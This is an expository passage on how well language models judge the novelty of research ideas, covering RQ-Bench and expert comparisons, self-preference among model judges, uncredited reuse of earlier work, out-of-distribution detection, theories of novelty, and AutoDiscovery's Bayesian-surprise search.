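### A benchmark for the novelty of research questions

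None of these tests measures whether an idea is new. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) addresses novelty with RQ-Bench, a collection of 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers. The papers date from January 2025 to April 2026 and were among the most cited in their fields. Because RQ-Bench uses questions instead of full proposals, the judge doesn't have to assess whether a method would work.

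For each paper, language models picked out the earlier works that had influenced it most and the gaps in those works that it addressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote the question that the paper set out to answer, called the reference question. People checked 50 of these questions against the papers and approved all of them.

Six proposer models each received the influential earlier works and had to write five new questions. If the street-tree trial were one of the papers, a proposer would get the studies of soil fungi and tree deaths that the trial builds on, but not the trial itself. The reference question might be whether soil from old trees helps young ones survive.

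Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had also proposed questions, were the judges. They scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap. The judge was given each question alone in one version, and the reference question together with a model's five questions in the other.

GPT-5.5 did best in both versions. When the judges saw questions one at a time, its best questions averaged 2.79 for originality, compared with 2.03 for the reference questions. Its lead grew when the judges saw the questions together. The share of cases in which both judges rated one of its questions less obvious than the reference rose from 27.2% to 49.1%, mostly because there were fewer ties.

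These win rates are inflated because Sinhahajari and colleagues compare the highest score among a model's five questions with the score of a single reference question. If the judge ranked all six at random without ties, one of the model's questions would come first five times out of six, or 83% of the time. Ties lower that figure, and they are common on a scale with only four scores. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that a model's typical question is more novel than the reference, or that the judge rates it as more novel.

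### Blind comparisons with experts

Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked two experts to compare the reference question with GPT-5.5's best question in 50 cases. The experts did not know which question was which, and they used the same definition of non-obviousness as the judges.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
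| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The disagreement is large, but the second expert's preference is weak evidence by itself. That expert chose the reference 28 times and GPT-5.5's question 19 times, and an expert with no preference would produce a margin at least that wide about a quarter of the time.

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, compared with the 49% expected by chance given how often each expert chose each side. The two model judges agreed in 52%, compared with 47% by chance. Neither pair was very consistent about which particular questions were less obvious. People and models differ here mainly in how much they lean overall towards one kind of question.

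The experts described many of GPT-5.5's questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. They said these questions imitated the form of a research gap without being very original. One such question might be whether a published method still works on one more dataset. A model judge would probably give it a high score because it includes both a gap and a way to fill it.

Two measures of textual similarity didn't expose the problem, since they rated the reference questions as closer to the background papers than the models' questions were. Sinhahajari and colleagues also asked Gemini directly how much each question depended on a single source. On a scale where 3 is the most dependent, the reference questions scored 0.47 and GPT-5.5's scored 1.35. Gemini could evidently detect this dependence, but its novelty scores didn't reflect it.

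The result is better evidence that the judges favour the kind of question models tend to ask than that they favour machine writing over human writing. People chose what the reference questions asked, but Gemini worded them. If Gemini had favoured its own wording, that would have helped the references and hurt GPT-5.5.

### Whether the two judges favoured themselves

RQ-Bench partially tests for self-preference, since both judges also proposed questions. The table gives the share of cases in which a judge rated at least one of a model's questions as less obvious than the reference when judging them together.

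| Proposer | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 39.5% | 31.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.3% | 53.3% |

Gemini and DeepSeek both preferred GPT-5.5's questions to their own, much as GPT-4o accepted more of Claude's tests than of its own in Automated Capability Discovery. This doesn't rule out self-preference, because if GPT-5.5's questions were much better than the others, a judge could overrate its own and still rank them second. The experts saw only GPT-5.5's questions, so there are no human judgments to compare with the scores Gemini and DeepSeek gave their own questions.

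The table does allow a rough calculation that Sinhahajari and colleagues don't make. Gemini put its own questions 5.8 points above DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek put Gemini's 3.3 points above its own. Without self-preference, the two gaps should be about equal. The difference is

(69.7 − 63.9) − (52.8 − 49.5) = 2.5 points

This is the sum of both judges' self-preference, since the quality of the questions and each judge's leniency cancel out. The same calculation gives 2.1 points for originality and 0.5 for addressing a gap. Differences this small could easily be chance. Gemini gave the six models win rates almost 16 points higher on average than DeepSeek did, so the choice of judge mattered far more than whether the judge had written the questions.

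Gemini may have favoured ideas from Gemma 4, though, which comes from the same company. Gemini ranked Gemma 4's ideas 6 points above DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek ranked them slightly below its own, a difference of 7.2 points between the two judges. Pombal and colleagues found that models favour others from the same family in other tasks, but one pair of models is too few to establish the pattern for novelty.

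This evidence suggests that strict self-preference, where a model overrates ideas it wrote itself, explains little of the high scores in RQ-Bench. The scores fit better with a preference that the judges share with other models, or with a general tendency to call questions novel. A shared preference is harder to avoid because it would remain if a developer replaced the judge with a similar model from another company.

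### When experts also find machine ideas more novel

The experts in RQ-Bench preferred the questions that people had pursued, but experts don't always do so. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that the prose wouldn't reveal the author, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing where they came from.

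The reviewers gave the machine ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. A model that rated the machine ideas as more novel would have agreed with the experts in this study, so such a rating isn't always a sign of bias.

The human ideas set a lower standard here than in RQ-Bench. Most of the writers came up with a new idea for the study within ten days, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The RQ-Bench references come from well-cited published papers. Whether machine ideas look novel to experts depends partly on the human ideas used for comparison.

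Claude wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and also ranked them by comparing pairs over five rounds. Given pairs of finished papers, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. But when Si and colleagues asked it to separate the ideas that reviewers had scored highest from those they had scored lowest, it was right only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer was right 43.3% of the time.

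Reviewers were not much better at predicting each other's judgments, scoring 56.1% on a similar test. A written idea leaves many details unspecified, and a judge evaluated against reviewers' judgments can't be more reliable than those judgments are.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by Si and colleagues, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea without choosing its source, and reviewers scored the resulting projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed from the proposal to the finished project.

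| Score | Change for machine ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure, and their lead disappeared. Human reviewers had therefore overrated them too, at least judged by what the projects later delivered. These reviewers had no reason to favour a model, so something about the proposals made them look better than they were.

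The fall in novelty is the hardest to interpret, because carrying out an idea doesn't change how novel it is. Reviewers of a finished project see more detail and may notice that the working version resembles existing methods. They may also give a disappointing project lower scores on everything. In the first study, novelty scores had a correlation of 0.72 with excitement scores, so some of the 1.05-point fall may reflect disappointment with the results.

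### When models judge machine work against people's

A preference for machine work is easiest to recognise as a mistake when the human work is known to be better. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of model capabilities. If one of these models preferred its own research plan to a staff member's plan that met the standard, it would be making a mistake.

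When a model compares its own work with a person's, though, the result combines M and S from the earlier equation. To separate them, a researcher would also have to have each model judge work of the same quality from a different model. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone deciding whether to trust a model that prefers its own research plan to a colleague's.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a December 2026 study in which 936 AI agents worked in shared online laboratories for 12 weeks and published 936 studies. People set the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. Language models rated the agents' studies lower for novelty and significance than comparable papers by people.

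The ratings were well founded, since the researchers found that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. With a gap that wide, model judges could modestly favor machine writing and still rate the agents' studies lower. But the result does rule out a bias so strong that they always prefer machine work. Many of the agents' studies were small variations on existing benchmarks, which is easier to see in a full paper than in a one-sentence research question.

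### What the bonuses do inside a loop

If a loop considers only its own model's ideas, and L, M and S are the same for every idea, they affect which ideas pass but not which idea ranks first. In the street-tree loop, where the pass mark is 7, a constant bonus of 3 points admits ideas that the foresters would score at 4. These ideas then enter the archive and shape later proposals.

Raising the pass mark to 10 doesn't solve the problem, because the scale ends there. With a bonus of 3 points, an idea that deserves a 7 and one that deserves a 9 both score 10. RQ-Bench has similar crowding near the top of its scale. On how well a question addressed a gap, GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 out of 3, and the weakest proposer's averaged 2.77. Scores this close to the maximum give a loop almost no basis for choosing between ideas.

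A bonus that varies from idea to idea does more damage, because it changes the ranking. If the judge gives familiar proposals a larger bonus, the loop will promote the watering idea over the gas-pipe idea, even when both come from the same model. Si and colleagues' study illustrates how far a model's ranking can differ from an expert's. One of the researchers chose 49 of Claude's ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the 49 that Claude had ranked highest. All the candidates were Claude's own, so a uniform bonus for its own ideas could not have caused the difference.

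Self-preference in the strict sense matters most when a loop combines ideas from different sources. A research group might add its members' suggestions to the model's and let the model decide which ones to pursue. If the model gives its own ideas even 1 extra point, a member's suggestion that deserves a 7 will lose to one of the model's that deserves a 6.5.

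## What a judge can recognise beyond its training data and concepts

Even a judge with no bias towards its own ideas would call the soil treatment new if it had never come across the forestry institute's trial. An idea can lie outside a model's knowledge in three ways. The simplest is a missing fact, as in this case.

Alternatively, the model may have learned every concept in an idea from training data that never brought them together. For example, the data may include articles about gas leaks that kill street trees and others about the fungi on tree roots, but nothing suggesting that the gas harms the trees by killing the fungi. The judge then has all the parts of the idea, but whether anyone has combined them before is again a question of fact.

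Finally, the judge may lack the concept it needs. In 1885, the botanist Albert Bernhard Frank introduced the term *mycorrhiza* for the joint organ that a fungus and a tree root can form, and argued that the fungus helps to feed the tree. A judge trained only on texts from before 1880 would have learned about roots, fungi and plant diseases, but it would have little reason to treat a fungus as part of a healthy root. So it might reject the soil treatment on the grounds that it would infect young trees.

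### Old ideas in new words

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume plagiarism in 50 machine-written research documents and search for the sources. The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check each score of 4 or 5. Those researchers confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including cases in which the earlier papers' authors could not be reached would raise the figure to 36%.

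Fourteen of the documents were examples that earlier researchers had chosen to publish, four from Si and colleagues' study and ten from the AI Scientist. Two of the four and three of the ten were among the confirmed cases. One of the proposals from Si and colleagues would build a "resonance graph" to estimate how certain a language model is of its answer. An earlier paper had used a "weighted adjacency matrix" for the same purpose, and the other steps of the two methods also match. Si and colleagues' reviewers, who were rating novelty and not looking for sources, had missed the match.

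The instruction to presume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least 2 points, and the 24% reflects these lower scores. The experts didn't examine human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether models borrow more than people do. It does show that an old idea can pass both an automated check and ordinary expert review.

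The experts considered only papers available by April 2024, when the training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended. The sources could therefore have been in the training data of Claude, which wrote most of the proposals. The system may also have given Claude these sources directly, because it retrieves papers on the topic before Claude proposes anything.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested models as judges. They had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as proposals that disguised their origin, then measured how often two models detected the copying.

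| Judge | From memory alone | With the source paper in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 89.0% |

Both models usually identified the match when given the source, so their main difficulty was recalling it. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that a model gains almost nothing from checking its own answers to factual questions. However, the test included only copied proposals, so it didn't measure how often either judge would mistake an original proposal for a copy.

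Gupta and Pruthi think GPT-4o did better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. If so, a model has an advantage when it judges its own proposals, because its own wording may help it recall the source. GPT-4o still missed two-thirds of the copies. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably recall more papers, but a forestry report with few readers would still be hard to recognise.

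A judge can also miss prior art that is almost certainly within its knowledge. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports that the AI Scientist classified micro-batching as novel, although machine-learning programmers routinely use this technique, which splits the data for each training step into smaller portions. The model behind the system could probably have explained micro-batching if asked. Testing a judge's knowledge therefore doesn't show whether it uses that knowledge in a verdict.

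### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

A judge that could tell when an idea was beyond its knowledge could at least withhold its verdict. Researchers working on *out-of-distribution detection* try to give programs this ability by having them identify inputs that come from a different source than their training data.

Low probability is not always a reliable sign of unfamiliar input, because a model can assign higher probability to unfamiliar input than to familiar input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained image models on pictures of common objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models then assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to pictures of the kind they were trained on. Part of the explanation is that the house-number pictures have a similar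 average but vary less, so they fall near the middle of the distribution the models learned.

The same thing can happen with research ideas. In the earlier street-tree figures, the model's own ideas average 1.92 bits of surprisal. A person who proposed only watering ideas would average 1.32 bits, because watering is the model's most probable kind of idea. A detector based on high surprisal would therefore rate this person's ideas as more typical of the model than the model's own.

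Better detectors exist, but none can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assuming something about the unfamiliar inputs. A useful detector has to accept most familiar inputs, and the unfamiliar ones might all resemble the inputs it accepts. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that in several broad settings no learning method is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector, however much familiar data it has. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They also find narrower settings in which detection can be learned.

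These results concern guarantees, so a detector can still do well on the inputs it actually receives. Fang and colleagues also assume that the detector learns only from familiar examples, whereas a language model's training text contains many discussions of whether ideas were new at the time.

Checking for prior art is nevertheless like the case of overlap. The proposal for the soil treatment would read the same whether or not the forestry institute had run its trial, so the judge has to know about the trial or find it.

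New concepts present a different difficulty. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that image classifiers detect new kinds of object by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a half-hidden dog could look novel, while an unknown animal with many dog-like features could pass as a dog. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and language models learn differently and from far more varied material. If the hypothesis also holds for language models, a judge could mistake a new concept for an old one when the proposal explains it in ordinary words, and could mistake a garbled old idea for a new one.

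### When the earlier work is in the prompt

Gupta and Pruthi's judges did well when they were given the right paper, but they only had to say whether two texts matched. Scoring novelty is harder. *Is this Idea Novel?* introduces RINoBench, a test built from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. It converts the reviewers' novelty ratings to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel") and leaves out papers on which the reviewers differed by more than a point.

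Each judge receives the scale, a summary of the idea, and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers on average. When the test was built, a language model checked that the summary or the related papers supported the reviewers' arguments. The prompt should therefore have contained the evidence for a low score.

None of the seven models tested, including GPT-5 and o3, identified any of the 15 ideas, out of 277 in the test, that the reviewers considered not novel. Because there were so few of these ideas, a larger test could find that the models identify some. But the models mostly gave scores of 3 and 4 and seldom used the ends of the scale. A loop that used such a judge and discarded only ideas with very low scores would discard almost nothing.

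The main measure in RINoBench is macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 100. For each of the five scores, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of that score that were right with the share of ideas deserving that score that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the five F1 values. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, at 17.2.

That is no better than guessing. If a judge ignored the ideas and drew scores at random in the same proportions as the reviewers' scores, its expected F1 for each score would be about that score's share of the ideas. The five shares add up to 100%, so the average F1 would be about 20.

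A second measure, the average distance from the reviewers' score, leads to a similar conclusion. It ranged from 0.93 to 1.04 points for the seven models. The reviewers gave 15 ideas a 1, 60 a 2, 87 a 3, 81 a 4 and 34 a 5, so a judge that always answered 3 would be off by

(15 × 2 + 60 × 1 + 87 × 0 + 81 × 1 + 34 × 2) / 277 = 0.86 points

Neither measure tests whether a model ranks ideas in roughly the right order. A judge whose scores were all one point too high would do badly on both but could still help choose among ideas.

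The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. They covered 85 to 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known, although the models also wrote longer lists, which made high coverage more likely. GPT-5 added more supported points about earlier work than the reviewers had made in total. Even so, a judge can evidently describe the overlap with earlier papers and then give a score that takes little account of it.

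*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) suggests that the models encode more information about novelty than their answers show. The researchers first tested six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and found that their judgements also clustered around the middle. Only Gemini 3 Pro identified any idea as not novel.

Schopf and colleagues then tried to extract the judgment before the model put it into words. While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a *hidden state*. They had nine open models reason about an idea without giving a score, and took the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with reviewers' scores, predicted the score from this hidden state. The program then added the predicted category to the text in words, and the model wrote its justification.

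This method beat the best alternative for each model by 22% on average, but its macro-F1 scores lay between 20.0 and 25.2, and guessing labels in the right proportions would give about 20. With 277 test ideas, chance alone can easily move a score by two or three points. Schopf and colleagues' explanation has some support, because the average over the nine models rose from 20.0 when the classifier used the hidden state from the start of the reasoning to 22.3 when it used the one from the end. The reasoning may therefore add a little information about novelty that a direct score would lose.

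This doesn't show that the model has a hidden opinion, because the classifier learned from people's scores and could be picking up anything in the hidden state that correlates with them, such as a topic that reviewers tend to find stale. To use the method in a same-model loop, a developer would need those human scores and access to the hidden states, which closed models don't provide.

### New combinations

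Models seem to work most readily with ideas that combine existing ones. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of these works to nine models and asked each for a new research idea.

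A language model then sorted all the ideas by which of seven kinds of gap motivated them, such as a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, or separate literatures that nobody had connected. The need to connect literatures motivated 12.1% of the human ideas but between 47.1% and 64.2% of each model's ideas. Similarly, combining or unifying existing approaches was the central method in 5.1% of the human ideas but in 22.5% to 38.7% of each model's ideas.

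In the street-tree example, a model given one paper on soil fungi and another on road salt would tend to propose a study of salt and fungi. A researcher given the same papers might do that too, but might also build a cheaper salt sensor or try to explain why one row of trees survived.

Chen and colleagues summarise the range of motives with a normalised entropy, which is 1 if all seven kinds are equally common and 0 if only one kind appears. It was 0.93 for the human ideas and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models' ideas.

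Part of the difference may come from the task. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages them to build bridges, and the human researchers had no such instruction. All nine models received this prompt, so their agreement doesn't rule it out as the cause. The human ideas also come from finished papers that had passed review, while the models' ideas had gone through no such selection. The labels are probably less of a problem. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine proposers, assigned them, but they agreed closely with two researchers' labels on a sample of 150 papers.

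A judge that scores one idea at a time would not notice that a set of ideas covers a narrow range. The labelling model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas about as specific as the human ones and slightly less formulaic, but more than a third of Claude's ideas would have had to change category to match the human mix of motives. Gupta and Pruthi found that machine-written titles were also more alike than human ones on the same topic, and that a simple program that looked only at the words could tell the two apart 94% of the time.

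These studies measure what models propose, so they don't show whether a model would recognise the value of an idea it rarely proposes. When the same model proposes and judges ideas, the judge would seldom see such an idea.

### New values, new descriptions and new concepts

Whether a judge can recognise a new concept depends partly on what counts as one. Artificial life researchers, who build simulations in which digital organisms evolve, have tried to define this. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) starts from a description of a system, called the model, and the concepts used to write it, called the meta-model, which it compares to the key of a map. The type of novelty depends on whether an event fits the description, requires a new description in the same concepts, or requires new concepts.

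Taylor (2018) adopts the same three types under different names in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*. The street-tree examples below assume a description that lists possible causes of tree death and the level of each.

| What has to change | Banzhaf and colleagues' term | Taylor's term | Street-tree example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value within the description | Variation | Exploratory novelty | Watering at night instead of midday |
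| The description, but not its concepts | Innovation | Expansive novelty | Adding road salt to the list of causes |
| The concepts themselves | Emergence | Transformational novelty | Treating root and fungus as one organ |

In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) present the concepts as a language for writing the description. They also allow for higher levels, where the way of defining such languages would change.

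An idea's level of novelty depends on the description it is compared with. Banzhaf and colleagues note that the extinction of a species counts as a variation if the description sets its population to zero, but as an innovation if the description drops the species. Similarly, in physics a storm is only a pattern in the air. Once it meets the legal definition of a hurricane, a government treats it as an entity with a name and may release reconstruction money for dykes that change the coast.

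The soil treatment would have required a concept that the judge trained on texts from before 1880 did not have. A present-day ecologist who knows about mycorrhiza might see it as a variation on existing practice.

These levels correspond roughly to Boden's kinds of creativity. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted way of thinking. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking so that previously impossible ideas become possible, as with Kekulé's benzene ring. A third kind, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

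Soros and colleagues also compare the two schemes, and Taylor matches expansive novelty with combinational creativity. The match is loose, because Taylor counts a recombination of existing components as exploratory if the current description already allows for it. The idea that gas kills trees by killing their fungi could therefore belong to either of the two lower levels. It is exploratory if the description already lets one cause act through another, and expansive if the description treats every cause as separate, because someone then has to add a new relationship.

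The schemes also differ on whether the lowest level counts as open-ended. Banzhaf and colleagues don't count endless variation, since a car also goes through many events without its structure changing. Taylor does count it if the variations are useful, because a fixed space can be too large to explore within the lifetime of the universe. A loop that kept finding better watering schedules would be open-ended for Taylor but not for Banzhaf and colleagues.

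Taylor measures novelty against the initial description and Banzhaf and colleagues measure it against the current one, so they would also classify a second discovery of the same type differently. Suppose a loop discovers the joint organ of root and fungus, adds it to the archive, and later discovers another partnership between two organisms. Banzhaf and colleagues would call the later discovery an innovation, because the concept already exists. Taylor would still call it transformational, on the grounds that each such discovery opens up new possibilities.

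In a same-model loop, novelty can be judged from either starting point, the model as it was at the end of training or the growing archive. If the prompt asks only whether an idea is new, the judge has to choose which one to use.

### Explaining a new concept to a judge with fixed weights

A model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use the model. Fixed weights don't necessarily limit a judge to recognising variations and innovations that fit the concepts it acquired in training.

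Abramsky and colleagues explain that a description cannot change if its language has no means of changing it. Calculus, for instance, has no procedure for adding an equation to a set of equations while someone is solving them, and most programming languages prevent a program from rewriting itself as it runs.

English can add concepts through definitions. A developer could tell the judge trained on texts from before 1880 that some fungi form a joint organ with tree roots and exchange nutrients with the tree. That explanation uses only words found in the judge's training texts. The judge could then apply the concept to the soil treatment without any change to its weights, much as a computer can run a program written after its processor was made.

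In OMNI, GPT-3's judgments of synonymous tasks improved once the prompt explained that the agent didn't know the words meant the same thing. The explanation gave GPT-3 a different standard of comparison without changing its weights, though such a standard is less demanding than a new scientific concept.

Fixed weights therefore don't confine a judge to one of the levels, but they do limit how much an explanation can help. Some concepts take a person years of exercises to learn, and a definition in the prompt may depend on several other concepts that the model also lacks. The explanation also affects later calls only if the program stores it and includes it again.

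It is also easier to follow an explanation than to notice that one is needed. If the proposal only said to leave the fungus on the roots, the judge from before 1880 would probably treat it as careless gardening. Whoever adds the explanation of mycorrhiza to the prompt has already recognised the new concept, which is the hardest part of the judge's work.

In a same-model loop, only the proposer can supply the explanation. That may be enough when the proposer has built the concept from ideas the model already has. But the judge knows the concept only as the proposer describes it, and the proposer can write a fluent definition of a confused concept. In OMNI, by contrast, the researchers knew their explanation was correct because they had built the agent.

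Stepney and Hoverd, in *Reflecting on Open-Ended Evolution*, argue that a simulation can be truly open-ended only if it can change both its description and its concepts while it runs. Their design lets a program turn a new pattern into a new class of object. An archive that stored definitions along with ideas would do something similar for a research loop, because later prompts could build on the new terms. But the way the model interprets those definitions would stay fixed. It is an open question whether that would eventually stop the loop from forming new concepts, and the answer probably depends on what definitions in ordinary language can express.

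Retraining wouldn't remove every limit either. Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, develop a logical theory of observers who are part of a system that keeps generating novelty. In their theory, the set of statements such an observer believes can never exactly match the set of true statements. This limit applies to people as much as to programs, so it gives no reason to prefer either as a judge. It also doesn't show which new ideas an observer will miss.

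They also show that observers in such a system can "agree to disagree", which the standard economic theory of knowledge rules out under its assumptions. So if a model and an ecologist disagree about the soil treatment, one of them may lack a concept even though both have reasoned correctly from what they know.

### Judging a breakthrough without hindsight

The most direct test of whether a model recognises new concepts would use a model whose training text ends before a breakthrough. Researchers would describe the breakthrough in the vocabulary of the time and mix it with failed proposals from the same period. Without the failed proposals, a judge that called every idea revolutionary would score perfectly. In a second round, researchers could add an explanation of the new concept. If the judge's verdict then improved, it could understand the concept but had failed to recognise it without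 the explanation.

Zhang and Evans ran part of such a test by measuring several open models' perplexity on papers published just after the models were trained. Average perplexity was higher for surprising papers, which suggests that the models' predictions were sensitive to something unusual in them, but they didn't ask the models to judge the papers.

RINoBench can't fill this gap. Its papers and their reviews went online more than a year before any of the models it tests were released, so a model may have been trained on them or on later work that made the ideas routine. Banzhaf and colleagues describe the general problem with an example from evolution. Someone who already describes a system as it is after a new species has appeared will not need to change that description to account for the species. A judge trained on modern botany would similarly struggle to recognise how strange the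 idea of mycorrhiza was in 1885.

Hindsight may also have affected RQ-Bench, in which model judges often rated GPT-5.5's research questions as less obvious than the questions behind well-cited papers. If some of those papers were in the judges' training data, their questions could have seemed obvious because the answers were familiar. GPT-5.5's questions may have had no published answers, so hindsight would not have made them seem obvious. The two human experts probably knew some of the papers too, yet both chose the published questions more often. Hindsight could therefore explain the disagreement only if it affected the models more than the experts.

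## Judging by results: how far an experiment surprises the model

A judge that rates an untested idea can use only its own knowledge and its prompt. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), developed mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, a non-profit laboratory) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, replaces the rating with an experiment. The system asks a language model whether it believes a hypothesis, tests the hypothesis on real data, and then asks the model again. It uses the change in the model's answers to guide what it tests next.

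### One experiment, step by step

The user supplies a dataset, a description of it, and a limit on the number of experiments, but no research question. Suppose the dataset records the species of a city's young street trees, how far each one stands from an old tree, and how long it lived. In one call, the model plans an analysis of these records. In another, it predicts the result as a hypothesis, for example that young trees within five metres of an old tree live longer.

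Before the analysis, the program asks the model repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true. The answers can vary from call to call, and the program takes the share of "true" answers as the strength of the model's belief. GPT-4o, the model in the main experiments, answered 30 times. In further calls, the model writes Python code for the analysis, corrects errors, summarises the output and checks it against the plan. The model then receives the results and answers the original question another 30 times.

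Running the code is the only one of these steps that doesn't use a language model. This means the trees' lifespans come from data rather than from the model, but it also limits the system to questions it can answer with existing data. AutoDiscovery couldn't test the soil treatment unless someone had already treated some trees and recorded what happened.

### From answers to a measure of surprise

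The program represents the model's belief as a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the possible probabilities that the data support the hypothesis. Two numbers, a and b, determine the curve. Its mean is a / (a + b), and it gets narrower as the numbers grow. The program starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely, then adds 1 to a for every "true" and 1 to b for every "false". If the model gives n answers each time, with k₀ "true" before the experiment and k₁ after it, the two distributions are

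before: Beta(1 + k₀, 1 + n − k₀)

after: Beta(1 + k₀ + k₁, 1 + (n − k₀) + (n − k₁))

With ten answers each time, the hypothesis about old trees might produce these figures:

| | "True" answers | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 2 of 10 | Beta(3, 9) | 0.25 |
| After the experiment | 9 of 10 | Beta(12, 10) | 0.545 |

Nine in ten of the later answers are "true", but the mean rises only to 0.545 because these answers are added to the earlier ones instead of replacing them.

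Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one:

BS = KL(after‖before)

In the example, it is about 3.5 bits. The program counts this as a surprise only if the mean crosses 0.5 or moves to or from exactly 0.5. Here the mean rose from 0.25 to 0.545, so the program records a surprise. If there had been seven "true" answers after the experiment, the mean would have reached only 0.45 and the program would have recorded none. Agarwal and colleagues call such an event a "surprisal", by which they mean a change of belief rather than the improbability of a text.

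The formula combines the model's initial belief with new evidence, which the model does badly unaided. In an addendum from February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues report that they tested this on the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. GPT-4o's initial belief was 0.96. After they gave it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had no initial belief. Using the formula to combine both sets of answers gave 0.74. The observer in AutoDiscovery is therefore the model and the formula together.

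The rule gives 30 answers after a flimsy analysis the same weight as 30 after a thorough one, so the strength of the evidence matters only if it affects the model's answers. The addendum introduces an adjustable weight for the evidence. It also replaces true-or-false answers with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that is only fairly confident may answer "true" nearly every time. A further option, "cannot comment", separates ignorance from conflicting evidence. The revised system rewards the size of the change in the mean, which is easier to interpret than a divergence, and it still counts changes just short of a threshold.

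### Steering the search

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To extend a branch, the model reads the experiments and results along it and proposes another. *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method familiar from game-playing programs, decides which branch to extend by giving each one a score:

score = surprises in the branch / visits to the branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to its parent) / visits to the branch)

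The first term is larger for branches that have produced surprises, and the second is larger for branches the program has rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance between them.

Suppose the program has visited a parent hypothesis 20 times. A branch about old trees has ten visits and four surprises, while a branch about watering has two visits and no surprises. If C is 1, the old-trees branch scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17 and the watering branch scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73, so the program tries watering again. If C were 0, it would choose old trees. After each experiment, the program updates the counts from that branch up to the top of the search tree.

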